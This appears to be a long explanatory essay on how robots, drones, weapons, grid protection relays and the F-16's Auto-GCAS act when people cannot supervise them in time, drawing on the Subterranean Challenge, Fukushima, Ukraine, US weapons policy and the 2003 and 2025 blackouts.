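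The software also kept checking whether the robot had enough energy for another step and the trip home. A second, more cautious planner then evaluated where the feet would go, giving risk five times as much weight as time. In the final, it stopped a robot from squeezing between two traffic cones that were too close together. But the first planner received no information about this, so it planned a route through the same gap several times.

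The robots had no satellite navigation underground, so each one worked out its movement by lining up successive laser scans with its map. This fails in a long, smooth corridor, where the scans look the same however far the robot has walked. When the software detected this problem, it used estimates from cameras, motion sensors or the leg joints instead. The robots' average position errors during the final ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 metres, within the 5 metres that the scoring allowed. A program at the base station that merged all four maps did worse. It made errors in a white corridor without visible features, and the supervisor mostly went back to the robots' own estimates.

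To extend the radio link, the supervisor drove a wheeled robot to the junction of the three areas, trailing up to 300 metres of optical fibre. Two of the walking robots also carried four radio relays each. The supervisor had to decide where to drop each relay, and he dropped only three of the eight. In its report, the team attributes this partly to the robots working successfully on their own and partly to the supervisor being too busy.

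### Coming back into range

The supervisor could tell a CERBERUS robot to explore only within radio range. If several attempts in a row to contact the base station failed, the robot walked back the way it had come until the link returned. Alternatively, the supervisor could let it explore out of range for a limited time before it had to head back. In the final, these time limits ranged from 5 to 13 minutes. The return could take as long again, so a robot might be away for up to 26 minutes. It stored its findings and transmitted them once it reconnected.

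The team preferred several short trips to a single long one because the supervisor could look at the results of each trip before choosing the next area. In a practice run the day before, it had also tried keeping every robot in range. The robots explored less than on the first practice day and scored 6 points instead of 7. DARPA had rearranged the course between the two runs, so the scores are weak evidence, but the team returned to something close to its first-day settings.

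Retracing a known path is a sensible fallback only while the path stays open. During the final, one of DARPA's obstacles blocked the robot ANYmal 1. After it had made no progress for a while, a monitoring program sent it a command to go back the way it came, but the obstacle blocked that path too. Only the supervisor could cancel the command, and without a radio link he did not know that the robot was still working. It stayed there for the rest of the round. ANYmal 4 got stuck in much the same way but within radio range, so the supervisor cancelled the command and sent the robot to explore elsewhere.

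This comparison is about as controlled as a competition is likely to allow, and it favours keeping the link. But the robot may not have needed a person. A rule to give up after a few minutes and look for another route might also have freed ANYmal 1, if there was another route.

### CSIRO Data61's shared map

The runner-up, CSIRO Data61, was led by Australia's national science agency. It used two tracked robots, two four-legged Spot robots made by Boston Dynamics, and two drones that rode on the tracked robots. *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that depended much more on the robots sharing data with each other.

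Whenever two robots came within range, they swapped maps and reports, including those they had received from others. A robot could therefore carry home the findings of one that had broken down. Each robot also held a map of everything the ground robots had shared with it, and they divided the work by bidding for tasks. The value of a task to a robot was

**c × λ<sup>τ</sup>**

where *c* is the task's reward, *τ* is the time until the robot would finish it, and *λ* is a number below 1. If *λ* were 0.9 per minute, a robot two minutes away would value the task at 0.81*c* and one five minutes away at 0.59*c*, so the nearer robot would win it. Robots deep in the course could go on bidding among themselves without the base station.

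One of the tasks was "return to synchronise", in which a robot headed towards the base until the two had exchanged all their data. A second robot could take over the task if it already held the same data and was closer.

CERBERUS rewarded robots for the amount of new space they might see. CSIRO Data61 had tried a similar approach but found that its robots abandoned narrow doorways for open areas, so it gave every exploration task the same reward instead. When a robot repeatedly failed to get through a path, CSIRO Data61's software removed that connection from its map, or heavily penalised it if a robot had used it before, and so looked for another route. Kottege and colleagues call this method effective but sometimes slow.

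Like CERBERUS, the team left it to its supervisor to drop relays. The team had written software to drop them automatically but did not use it in competition, because a badly placed relay could block a narrow tunnel.

### A tie at 23

CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 each found 23 of the 40 objects. The tie-break went to the team whose last successful report came earlier. CERBERUS scored its last point with more than a minute left and CSIRO Data61 with 25 seconds left, so CERBERUS took the $2 million first prize. The third team, MARBLE, scored 18, and the others scored between 2 and 17. One run each is far too little to show which of the top two systems was better.

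The four walking robots of CERBERUS, the winning team, covered more than 1.7 kilometres without a fall, but their operating times add up to only about half the time they spent in the course. The one drone the team launched explored the upper part of the staging area instead of the cave, and a safety pilot had to land it. CSIRO Data61 lost more machines, and by the closing minutes only one of its robots could still move.

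| Robot | What happened in the final | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ANYmal 1 (CERBERUS) | An obstacle blocked its way, out of contact | Stuck until the end |
| ANYmal 4 (CERBERUS) | An obstacle blocked its way, in contact | The supervisor redirected it |
| Bingo (Spot) | Fell in the cave after 22 minutes | Another robot carried back some of its data |
| Rat (tracked) | Lost a track on a mine rail after about 28 minutes | Blocked a route for the others |
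| Bluey (Spot) | Fell after about 40 minutes | The last working robot came close enough to collect its data |

That last robot, Bear, had trouble reaching the fallen ones. An obstacle had closed one passage, the broken-down Rat blocked another, and Bear, with a drone on its back, was too tall for the remaining tunnel. The supervisor launched the drone in a cavern the robots had already searched, just to get rid of it, and then sent Bear through. The team scored its final point over the link Bear established.

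Nobody had programmed a robot to treat its own cargo as an obstacle. A general-purpose agent might manage this kind of improvisation, which decided whether the team scored its 23rd point. But it also depended on the supervisor knowing where all the robots were, and no robot out of contact could have had that information.

### What the supervisors did

CSIRO Data61 recorded how each ground robot spent its operating time.

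| Mode | Rat | Bear | Bluey | Bingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot chose its own tasks | 66% | 13% | 14% | 11% |
| Robot chose within areas a person had given priority | 0% | 0% | 31% | 73% |
| Person assigned a task, destination or relay drop | 22% | 71% | 53% | 15% |
| Person steered by joystick | 13% | 17% | 2% | 1% |

The supervisor's choices influenced three of the four robots for more than 85% of their operating time, but the supervisor steered them directly for only a small part of it. The supervisor mostly decided where a robot should work and let it find its own way. In both practice runs, a Spot robot fell on the same train tracks within ten minutes. Before Bluey entered that area in the final run, the supervisor lowered the priority of the region leading to the tracks, and Bluey took another route.

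The team arrived at this arrangement after trying others. In 2019 its supervisor set destinations by hand. In 2020 the robots explored by themselves and he could not guide the exploration at all. By the final he could guide it again, with better tools. Meanwhile, in cave tests, the tracked robots rolled over several times, mostly when an operator took the controls and forced a robot along a route its software had rejected. Kottege and colleagues concluded that the software handled rough ground better than a remote operator did, but that human help still considerably improved its choice of where to explore.

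Supervisors also screened the reports, which nearly overwhelmed them. CSIRO Data61's robots sent 203 reports, but only 29 were of real artefacts. A random selection of 45 reports would have contained about six real ones. Team CERBERUS had set its gas sensors to respond at half the official concentration so that they would detect a leak from farther away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes, and the supervisor scored nothing between the 15th and 33rd minutes while he worked through the queue and controlled the other robots.

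In *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, Biggie and Heckman write that team MARBLE's software allowed exploration with minimal human intervention, but two critical interventions took up 14 of the 60 minutes. The organisers, in an analysis summarised by Kottege and colleagues, called the supervisor both an enabler of the mission and its weak link.

A second supervisor would have relieved much of this load, and a real rescue team could provide one. Better software could also help, such as a general-purpose model that sorts pictures at the base station while a person checks the results.

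### Learned skills and hand-written rules

Both teams tried using machine learning to control movement, with different results. CERBERUS trained its walking program entirely in simulation, on randomly generated ground. The team deliberately corrupted the sensor data so that the program would learn to ignore its map when the map was unreliable. The same program handled stairs, rails and loose rock.

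CSIRO Data61 trained a program to steer its 78-centimetre-wide tracked robots through narrow gaps. The program succeeded in 93% of simulated attempts but only 73% of real ones, and the team chose a hand-written planner instead. The tunnels in the competition final were far narrower than any the team had practised in. The planner handled them, though slowly, and Kottege and colleagues would not have expected the learned program to cope.

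These programs were narrow systems, whether people wrote the rules or a computer learned them. Their success depended on how well the rules or training prepared them for terrain that nobody had seen beforehand.

### A cable at Fukushima

After the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, its operator, Tepco, used robots to survey the reactor buildings. Tests had indicated that radio would be unreliable inside, so engineers fitted a tracked robot called Quince with a communications cable. This let people see through its cameras and steer it the whole way.

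On 20 October 2011, Quince stopped working on the third floor of the unit 2 building while measuring radiation. Nuclear Engineering International reports that its cable had snagged. Modern Power Systems gives the radiation level on that floor as 40 millisieverts an hour. A worker there would reach the recommended average annual limit of 20 millisieverts in half an hour. Someone could perhaps have gone in to fetch the robot, but with a real risk to their health.

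The cable let people control Quince on five earlier missions, but it caused the sixth to fail. If Quince had been able to map its route and drive back alone, as the robots in Kentucky could ten years later, it might have survived a broken cable. A cable that is caught but still attached is a harder problem, because the robot would also need a way to release it.

Other robots besides Quince were lost at Fukushima. Asama (2024), a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, lists communication failures, operator mistakes and radiation damage as the direct causes of these losses, and adds that the robots were prototypes in an unknown environment. More autonomy would address the communication failures and perhaps the operator mistakes, but not the radiation damage. Engineers planning to remove melted fuel from unit 2 instead designed an 18-metre arm that stays physically attached to its operators.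 Such an arm can be very heavy for what it carries; this one weighs 4.6 tonnes and can carry 10 kilograms.

### Why rescuers steer by hand

Robin Murphy, an American roboticist, has taken robots to disasters since the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001. Operators remotely controlled every robot used there between 11 and 21 September. In *Trial by Fire*, Murphy (2004) explains that this was because the rubble was more complex than expected, the sensors were limited, and the users had to accept the machines. The robots found no survivors, but they found many sets of remains.

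Murphy (2019) adds in her slides that people notice things in the pictures that nobody told them to look for, and that many people watch the displays at once. "Operators turn off the autonomy", she notes. She made a similar point in Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert*, after an apartment building collapsed in Florida in 2021. In the first phase of a response, people want to see in real time as they look for victims and damage. "They don't want full autonomy in that instance, if ever", she said, though they do want robots that are easier to use.

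This seems to contradict the results of the Subterranean Challenge, where a team that steered every robot by hand would have struggled. Coordinated Robotics tried it in the 2020 round, and its operator could drive only one robot at a time, and only within range of the video link. But the competition differed from a disaster in ways that favoured autonomy. It allowed only one supervisor, rather than the crowd that gathers around the screens in a disaster, and it published the list of objects in advance. A detector can learn to recognise a red backpack, but Murphy says of real disasters that "we don't know how to model what we're looking for".

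Someone may die if a robot misses a survivor or disturbs unstable rubble, even when the robot follows its rules correctly. Rescuers therefore have good reason to want a person watching the camera feed for as long as the communication link lasts.

Long before the competition, Kruijff (2012) quoted "(Robin) Murphy's Law", which holds that any robot deployment will fall short of its intended level of autonomy and leave people without good ways to coordinate with the robot. CSIRO Data61 avoided part of this problem by letting its supervisor choose how much control to take, from specifying a general area of interest to steering by joystick.

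Murphy still did not favour full autonomy in 2025. She told Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025) that her group had first assumed its robots would all be autonomous, but found that "operations have to be co-operative". She said that disasters vary too much for anyone to simulate the full range. She also said a robot should be clever enough to spare its operator the tedious details of steering.

A general-purpose model might let a robot do more while it is out of contact with its operators. It could recognise that a door has shut, or report something unusual that is not on its list of things to find. Computing power is less of an obstacle than on a distant spacecraft, since the CERBERUS robots already carried graphics processors. Such a model would be most useful on a robot like ANYmal 1, which had time to process information but could not reach its operators. When a robot can still reach its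 operators, rescuers prefer to look for themselves.

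## Aircraft and drones that lose their radio link

An aircraft that loses its radio link can't stop and wait or walk back until the link returns, as a robot in a cave can. It has to keep flying or come down, and it may be above people or near other aircraft. Civil aviation handles this with a lost-link procedure, which sets in advance what a vehicle does if it loses contact with its operator. Armed forces have a harder problem because an enemy can cut the link.

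### Hold, return, continue or land

A drone usually waits a short time in case the link comes back. After that, its procedure may be to circle at a set point, fly home, continue along its planned route or land. Flying home makes sense over empty country, but in busy airspace a sudden turn could take the drone into the traffic behind it. Landing removes the danger to other aircraft but may endanger people on the ground.

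Air traffic controllers need to know beforehand which option the operators have picked. Suppose a drone 30 km from its base loses its link, circles for two minutes and then flies home at 120 km/h. Controllers know that it will arrive 17 minutes later, and by what route, so they can keep other aircraft away. A more intelligent drone might find a better route, but unless it could transmit its choice, controllers would have to clear far more airspace.

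The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reserves transponder code 7400 for drones that have lost their link, so that controllers know the aircraft is following its stored procedure. In authorisations for government drones, the FAA has required procedures that avoid unexpected turns and changes of height. Its Part 107 rules for small commercial drones do not prescribe a manoeuvre, but they require the pilot to make sure that the drone poses no undue hazard if control fails for any reason. European Union rules require several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to regain the link or, failing that, to end the flight in a way that reduces the risk to others.

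### A procedure that needed an engine

A lost-link procedure can fail if the aircraft has another fault. On 25 April 2006, the pilot of a US border-patrol drone, a Predator B, switched control to a second console after the first one locked up. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the accident, a lever on the second console was in the position that cut off fuel, so the engine stopped. The pilot saw the drone losing height but did not know why, so he cut the link to start the lost-link procedure.

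The procedure was for the drone to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until someone regained contact. Without engine power it could not climb, and it crashed in a thinly populated residential area near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. The procedure was reasonable for the situation its designers had in mind, as was the abort command that may have trapped Autosub2 under the ice.

A lost-link procedure can also fail to start. In August 2010, a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. It should have flown home, but a software fault prevented this. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control, as Elisabeth Bumiller reported in *The New York Times*.

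### Jamming in Ukraine

A jammer transmits on the frequencies a drone uses and drowns out its operator's signal. It can also block satellite navigation, so the drone may lose contact with its operator and be unable to determine its position. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, most drones that lose their link fall out of the sky or drift off course. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, so each army has a strong reason to jam the other's drones and to make its own less dependent on radio.

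Onboard navigation deals with part of the problem by letting a drone estimate its position from camera images, much as Perseverance does on Mars. The link often fails near the target, where jammers are likely to be and hills or buildings block a low-flying drone's signal. With last-stage guidance, the operator chooses a target while the link still works, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it.

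The software therefore takes over for only a short time. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 500 metres from the target, the operator's decision is 20 seconds old when the drone arrives. A civilian could walk into the area during those 20 seconds, but far more could change if the drone spent 20 minutes searching for its own target.

In an earlier CSIS report (2025), Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. This wartime estimate is rough, but even half that gain would explain why manufacturers are working on the technology.

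Another motive for autonomy is to save personnel. According to CSIS, a single strike by a small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Autonomy could reduce that number even where the link works. By the timing test, jamming makes supervision impossible while it lasts, whereas a shortage of pilots only makes it harder to staff. As an alternative to autonomy, both armies also fly drones that trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the fibre limits their range and can snag, as Quince's cable did at Fukushima.

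It is unclear how far either side has gone beyond these narrow functions. CSIS writes that target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded full autonomy on board a drone, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, CSIS writes that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" has a weaker meaning in the second.

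### The case for letting a cut-off weapon choose

Some military writers want weapons that can find their own targets after losing contact. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that such weapons are increasingly critical because the United States may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A weapon that needs an operator's approval for every target would be useless there once the enemy jammed its radio link. Sending people closer to maintain control would put them in danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS.

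The *War on the Rocks* article also disputes the idea that people continuously supervise today's weapons. Many weapons cannot be recalled after launch, so human judgement has to come beforehand, when a commander decides whether to use them. This is a fair point, but the commander judges less when sending a weapon to search an area than when firing a missile at a known building. In a search, the commander has judged only the area and the kind of target, and has to trust the weapon to tell a tank from a tractor.

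Designers can require a machine that loses its link to abort, or to attack only targets that a person has already chosen. The second rule preserves much of the machine's military value against bridges, radar stations and other fixed targets. It also allows an attack on a vehicle that the operator picked out in the last few seconds before the link failed.

It works less well against targets that move or that nobody has found yet. After an hour, a ship travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere within 55 km of its last known position. An operator could still choose one ship and let the weapon search for it, provided the weapon could distinguish it from others. If the weapon may attack any enemy warship it finds, the weapon makes the final selection.

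The case for letting an aircraft attack after it loses its radio link is strongest far out at sea, where a defined area may contain warships and no civilians. In a city, the aircraft would have many more chances to mistake a civilian for a target, and its operators could not call it back. Poor communications can affect both places, but that alone does not justify giving the aircraft the same authority in both.

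### Directive 3000.09 before and after 2023

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, included a rule for lost links. It applied to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected, when they were on unmanned platforms. If communications degraded or failed, these weapons must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already chosen.

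The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023, does not contain that sentence. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list published under the department's newer name, the Department of War, still showed the 2023 version. Any later revision may have changed the rules.

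The 2023 text still restricts a weapon that loses contact, though less directly:

- **Limits on time and place.** A weapon must complete its attack within the period, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Without a link it cannot get that input, so it has to stop.
- **Approval of autonomous modes.** A semi-autonomous weapon that started choosing its own targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and again before the armed forces use it.
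- **Testing against an enemy.** Tests must show that the weapon works as expected against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. As Human Rights Watch (2023) observes, the directive keeps the earlier list of possible causes of failure, which includes degraded communications and jamming.

Under these rules, an approved autonomous weapon that loses its link may continue operating and choose targets as long as it stays within its limits. The *War on the Rocks* article points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which could easily arise in a war with heavy jamming.

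The change from 2012 may matter less than it appears, because the old sentence covered only semi-autonomous weapons, which by definition attack only targets an operator has selected. A weapon designed to select its own targets would have fallen outside that category under either version. But the 2012 sentence stated a plain requirement that engineers could test by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did. Under the 2023 version, they have to work out the same requirement from a definition and a review procedure.

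One exception to the senior review also depends on the link. The department exempts some defensive weapons because an operator supervises them and can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. These include weapons placed away from the base they protect and connected to it by a network. If the network fails, the operator can no longer provide the supervision that justified the exemption. The directive has no separate rule for a network failure, although the general limits on time and place still apply.

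Congress may add its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require weapons to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have fail-safes that enable manual control. Under a strict reading, this would rule out a weapon that keeps choosing targets when nobody can reach it, for example because its link is jammed, but a looser reading would require only that these controls work while a link exists.

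### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding international rules. In its position of May 2021, it called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For the rest, it recommended limiting:

- targets, for example to objects that are military by nature
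- the duration, area and scale of use
- the situations of use, for example to places without civilians

It also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons effectively, and to intervene and switch them off in time.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. This probably excludes a drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its operator has just chosen. A weapon that searches the open sea for warships would meet the definition, but it could still comply with most of the ICRC's limits. It would not meet the supervision requirement if jamming prevented anyone from switching it off. Advocates of autonomy directly disagree with the ICRC on this point, because they want the weapon for times when nobody can reach it.

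### An opponent who can trigger the procedure

Civil lost-link procedures are designed for links that fail by accident. An enemy, like an attacker on a computer network, will cut the link when the machine's response would do the most harm or be easiest to exploit.

| What the drone does when cut off | What an enemy could gain by jamming it |
|---|---|
| Lands | The drone itself, perhaps intact |
| Flies home | An end to the mission, and a clue to where the base is |
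| Circles | Time to shoot it down |
| Continues to a chosen target | An attack that nobody can call off if civilians arrive |
| Chooses new targets | A chance to mislead it with decoys while nobody can correct it |

Iran may have used the first of these responses in December 2011, when it captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then misled it about its position so that it landed in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. There is no public proof of either account.

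A predictable lost-link procedure helps air traffic controllers, but it also helps an enemy who learns it. Armed forces can reduce this problem by varying the route home or the waiting time, without giving the machine more authority over other decisions, such as the choice of target.

An invented example illustrates how much an enemy could increase the risk. Suppose a weapon is allowed to choose its own targets when it loses its radio link, and it picks a wrong one on 2% of the missions where that happens. If links fail by chance on 5% of missions, 1,000 missions produce 50 lost links and about one wrong attack, which is what testers would expect if they cut the link at random. If the enemy jams every mission, wrong attacks rise to about 20. If it also uses decoys that raise the error rate to 10%, they rise to about 100.

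The same reasoning counts against a rule to abort. Accidental failures would end only 5% of these missions, but an enemy with enough jammers could end all of them, so commanders have reason to want weapons that continue without a link. However, the owner of a weapon that aborts loses a mission and perhaps the weapon, whereas a weapon that continues and picks the wrong target may kill people who had no part in the decision.

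An enemy might want a weapon to attack the wrong target. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary that opponents could manipulate hastily fielded weapons so that they kill civilians or friendly troops. Such an incident could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces, which could help the enemy more than shooting the weapon down.

If a weapon has the same authority with and without a radio link, an enemy can't give it extra permissions by jamming the link. But jamming can still stop an operator from cancelling an attack. Before launch, commanders therefore have to ask whether they would accept everything the weapon is allowed to do if they could never call it back. They might accept that for a strike on an isolated radar station within the next ten minutes. For an open-ended search near a town, a weapon that aborts when jammed is the better choice, even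 though the enemy will sometimes make it abort.

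## Protective systems that act faster than people

Unlike the operator of a jammed drone, power grid operators have a working link, live readings and colleagues to consult. But when lightning hits a line, the damage can happen before anyone has read the screen. Engineers therefore leave the response to a device that measures some quantity, such as current, and takes one fixed action when the quantity crosses a limit.

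### From a lightning strike to an open breaker

Lightning can cause a fault, or short circuit, by making the air between a power line and its tower conduct electricity. The current can then jump to many times its normal level and wreck equipment. *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes how protective devices respond. Sensors pass the voltage and current to a protective relay, which detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the line.

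These are typical times for a high-voltage line in North America, where the current completes 60 cycles a second and each cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds:

| Time after the strike | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | Current jumps and voltage drops |
| About 17 ms | The relay recognises a fault and signals the breaker |
| 17–50 ms | The breaker's contacts separate, but current still flows between them as an arc |
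| 50–70 ms | The arc goes out as the alternating current passes through zero |
| About 200 ms | A person waiting for a signal could press a button |
| Up to 500 ms | The breaker closes again, in case the fault has cleared |

The 200 milliseconds is only the time a person takes to react to a signal they expect. An operator would also have to work out which of many lines had failed.

Many line relays detect faults by dividing voltage by current:

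**apparent impedance = voltage / current**

Suppose a line normally runs at 200,000 volts and 1,000 amps, which gives 200 ohms. A short circuit nearby might halve the voltage and raise the current to 10,000 amps, which gives 10 ohms. A relay that trips below 40 ohms would easily distinguish the short circuit from normal operation.

Relays also back each other up. Zone 1 covers most of a relay's own line, and the relay trips at once for a fault there. Zone 3 reaches well past the end of the line, in case a relay or breaker farther along fails. It normally waits one or two seconds so that nearer equipment can act first. To detect distant faults, zone 3 needs a higher impedance limit, say 90 ohms. But a healthy line at 180,000 volts and 2,250 amps has an apparent impedance of 80 ohms, so a zone 3 relay could trip on a heavy load as if it were a distant fault.

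### Missing a fault or tripping wrongly

Engineers call a relay's ability to trip when it should **dependability**, and its ability to stay still when it should **security**. Changing the limit usually improves one at the expense of the other. Adding relays can shift the balance too. Suppose each relay misses 1% of faults and trips wrongly in 1% of the situations where it should do nothing, and that relays err independently:

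| Arrangement | Misses a fault | Trips wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two relays, both must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Three relays look much better on both measures, but they cost more, and the advantage disappears if an engineer enters the same wrong setting in all three.

Grid engineers have usually favoured dependability. A missed fault can destroy a generator or transformer, and it forces more distant relays to cut off a larger area. Losing one healthy line seldom matters because the power takes another route, but this reasoning fails when the other routes are already full.

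ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) counts protection system misoperations, including missed, late and unnecessary trips, in one region of the United States. They fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. Human error caused 39% of misoperations between 2020 and 2024, through wrong settings, faulty designs or mistakes left behind after maintenance. In one of the riskiest cases of 2024, a protection system failed to disconnect a generator during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. Relays act without human help but depend on the people who set them up, whose mistakes may go unnoticed for years until a fault reveals them.

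### The 2003 blackout in North America

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The trouble began slowly, as lines in Ohio sagged into untrimmed trees and computer failures at the utility FirstEnergy kept its operators from seeing how serious the situation was.

According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the failure sped up at 16:05:57, when a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, although the line had no short circuit. The relay worked as designed. The line was carrying more than its emergency rating at a low voltage, which gave the relay a reading like that of a distant fault.

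Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to do the same job. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Power then surged around Lake Erie, and thousands of lines, generators and other devices switched off or changed state in under three minutes.

The overloaded lines could have stayed in service longer. A line takes time to heat up and sag, and one in Ohio had carried 160% to 180% of its normal rated load for 20 minutes before it tripped. The Task Force estimated that without the zone 2 and 3 trips, the grid might have stayed stable for another 15 minutes to an hour. In that time, operators might have recognised the problem and cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. By the timing test, the relays made human intervention impossible when it might still have worked, because they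 left operators too little time before the harm occurred.

The relays also did some good. Fast trips on long lines in Pennsylvania separated the failing area from the rest of the grid and helped stop the failure from spreading. Power plants that disconnected themselves avoided damage and could help restart the system. But some plants disconnected too readily because their generator relays tripped when voltage fell to 90% of normal, although the Task Force noted that a motor stalls only at about 70%.

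### The overvoltage cascade in Spain and Portugal

In 2003 the relays reacted to low voltage and heavy loads. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after the voltage rose too high. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators on its investigation, calls this the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

The voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, regardless of the voltage. When large plants of this type cut their output by about 500 megawatts just after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates the change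 at about 100 megavars. The voltage rose, and then relays began disconnecting plants altogether.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW starts to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
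| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars. Without them the voltage rose for their neighbours, whose relays then faced the same choice. The next relay trips if

**voltage rise from the last trip ≥ relay's limit − voltage before the trip**

Suppose three power plants each have a relay that protects the plant by disconnecting it when its voltage reaches 440 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage at the remaining plants by 5 kilovolts. The plants start at 439, 435 and 431 kilovolts. If the voltage rises by 1 kilovolt at all three, the first plant disconnects. This raises the second to 441, so it disconnects too, and the third then reaches 442 and disconnects.

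Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, but staff had to switch on the rest by hand. The first two large trips were 19 seconds apart, which is about a hundred times as long as a simple human reaction but still very short for working out why a transformer has tripped, choosing a reactor and connecting it. Albustami and Taha report that the investigators concluded manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds.

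Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that at least ten of the relay trips broke the applicable requirements. Some relays had limits that were too low, and some tripped without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

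The automatic defence plans also worked as designed, but their designers had prepared mainly for a shortage of generation. In a shortage, cutting off customers brings supply and demand back into balance. Here, disconnecting pumps and customers helped push the voltage up further.

The investigators recommended more automation, including reactors that switch automatically and power plants that adjust their reactive power to the voltage. A plant that helps lower the voltage may not have to disconnect. The investigators also told grid operators to check generators' protection settings, which people have time to do.

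### How Auto-GCAS saves a fighter pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is a form of runtime assurance that can overrule the pilot. It is meant to prevent a common cause of death among F-16 pilots: flying a working aircraft into the ground after becoming disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

Auto-GCAS repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. Estimate the jet's position, speed and orientation.
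2. Predict the path it would take if it rolled upright and pulled up now.
3. Compare that path with a stored map of terrain heights, plus a safety margin.
4. If the path clears the terrain, leave the pilot alone.
5. If the path is about to touch the margin, roll upright and pull up at about five times the force of gravity.
6. Return control once the jet is clear.

Because the program predicts the escape and not just the current course, a pilot may dive at a mountain for as long as a pull-up would still work. At a steady speed *v*, the height a jet loses while pulling out of a dive is roughly

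***v*²(1 − cos *γ*) / (*g*(*n* − 1))**

where *γ* is the dive angle, *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, and *n* is the strength of the pull as a multiple of gravity. At 250 metres per second, 30 degrees and a pull of 5, that is about 210 metres. If rolling upright takes a second, the jet loses another 125 metres, so the program has to act about 340 metres above flat ground, less than three seconds before impact. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to respond would have to sound 250 metres higher, and would often go off during deliberate low flying.

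The designers of Auto-GCAS required it first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent a collision. They put collision prevention last because pilots might switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto-GCAS therefore favours security over dependability, the reverse of the usual choice on the grid. It also goes into standby if it detects unreliable data. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override it.

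The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to collisions with the ground and estimates that the automatic avoidance system can prevent 98% of them. The laboratory helped develop the system, so the 98% estimate is not independent. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada within about six months of each other. In the first case, the software took over at about 2,600 feet.

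Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count for the F-16, crediting the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three single-seat F-22s, for a total of 16 pilots. Neither count is dated, so there may have been more saves since. Counting a save also requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easier when the pilot was unconscious than when the pilot was distracted.

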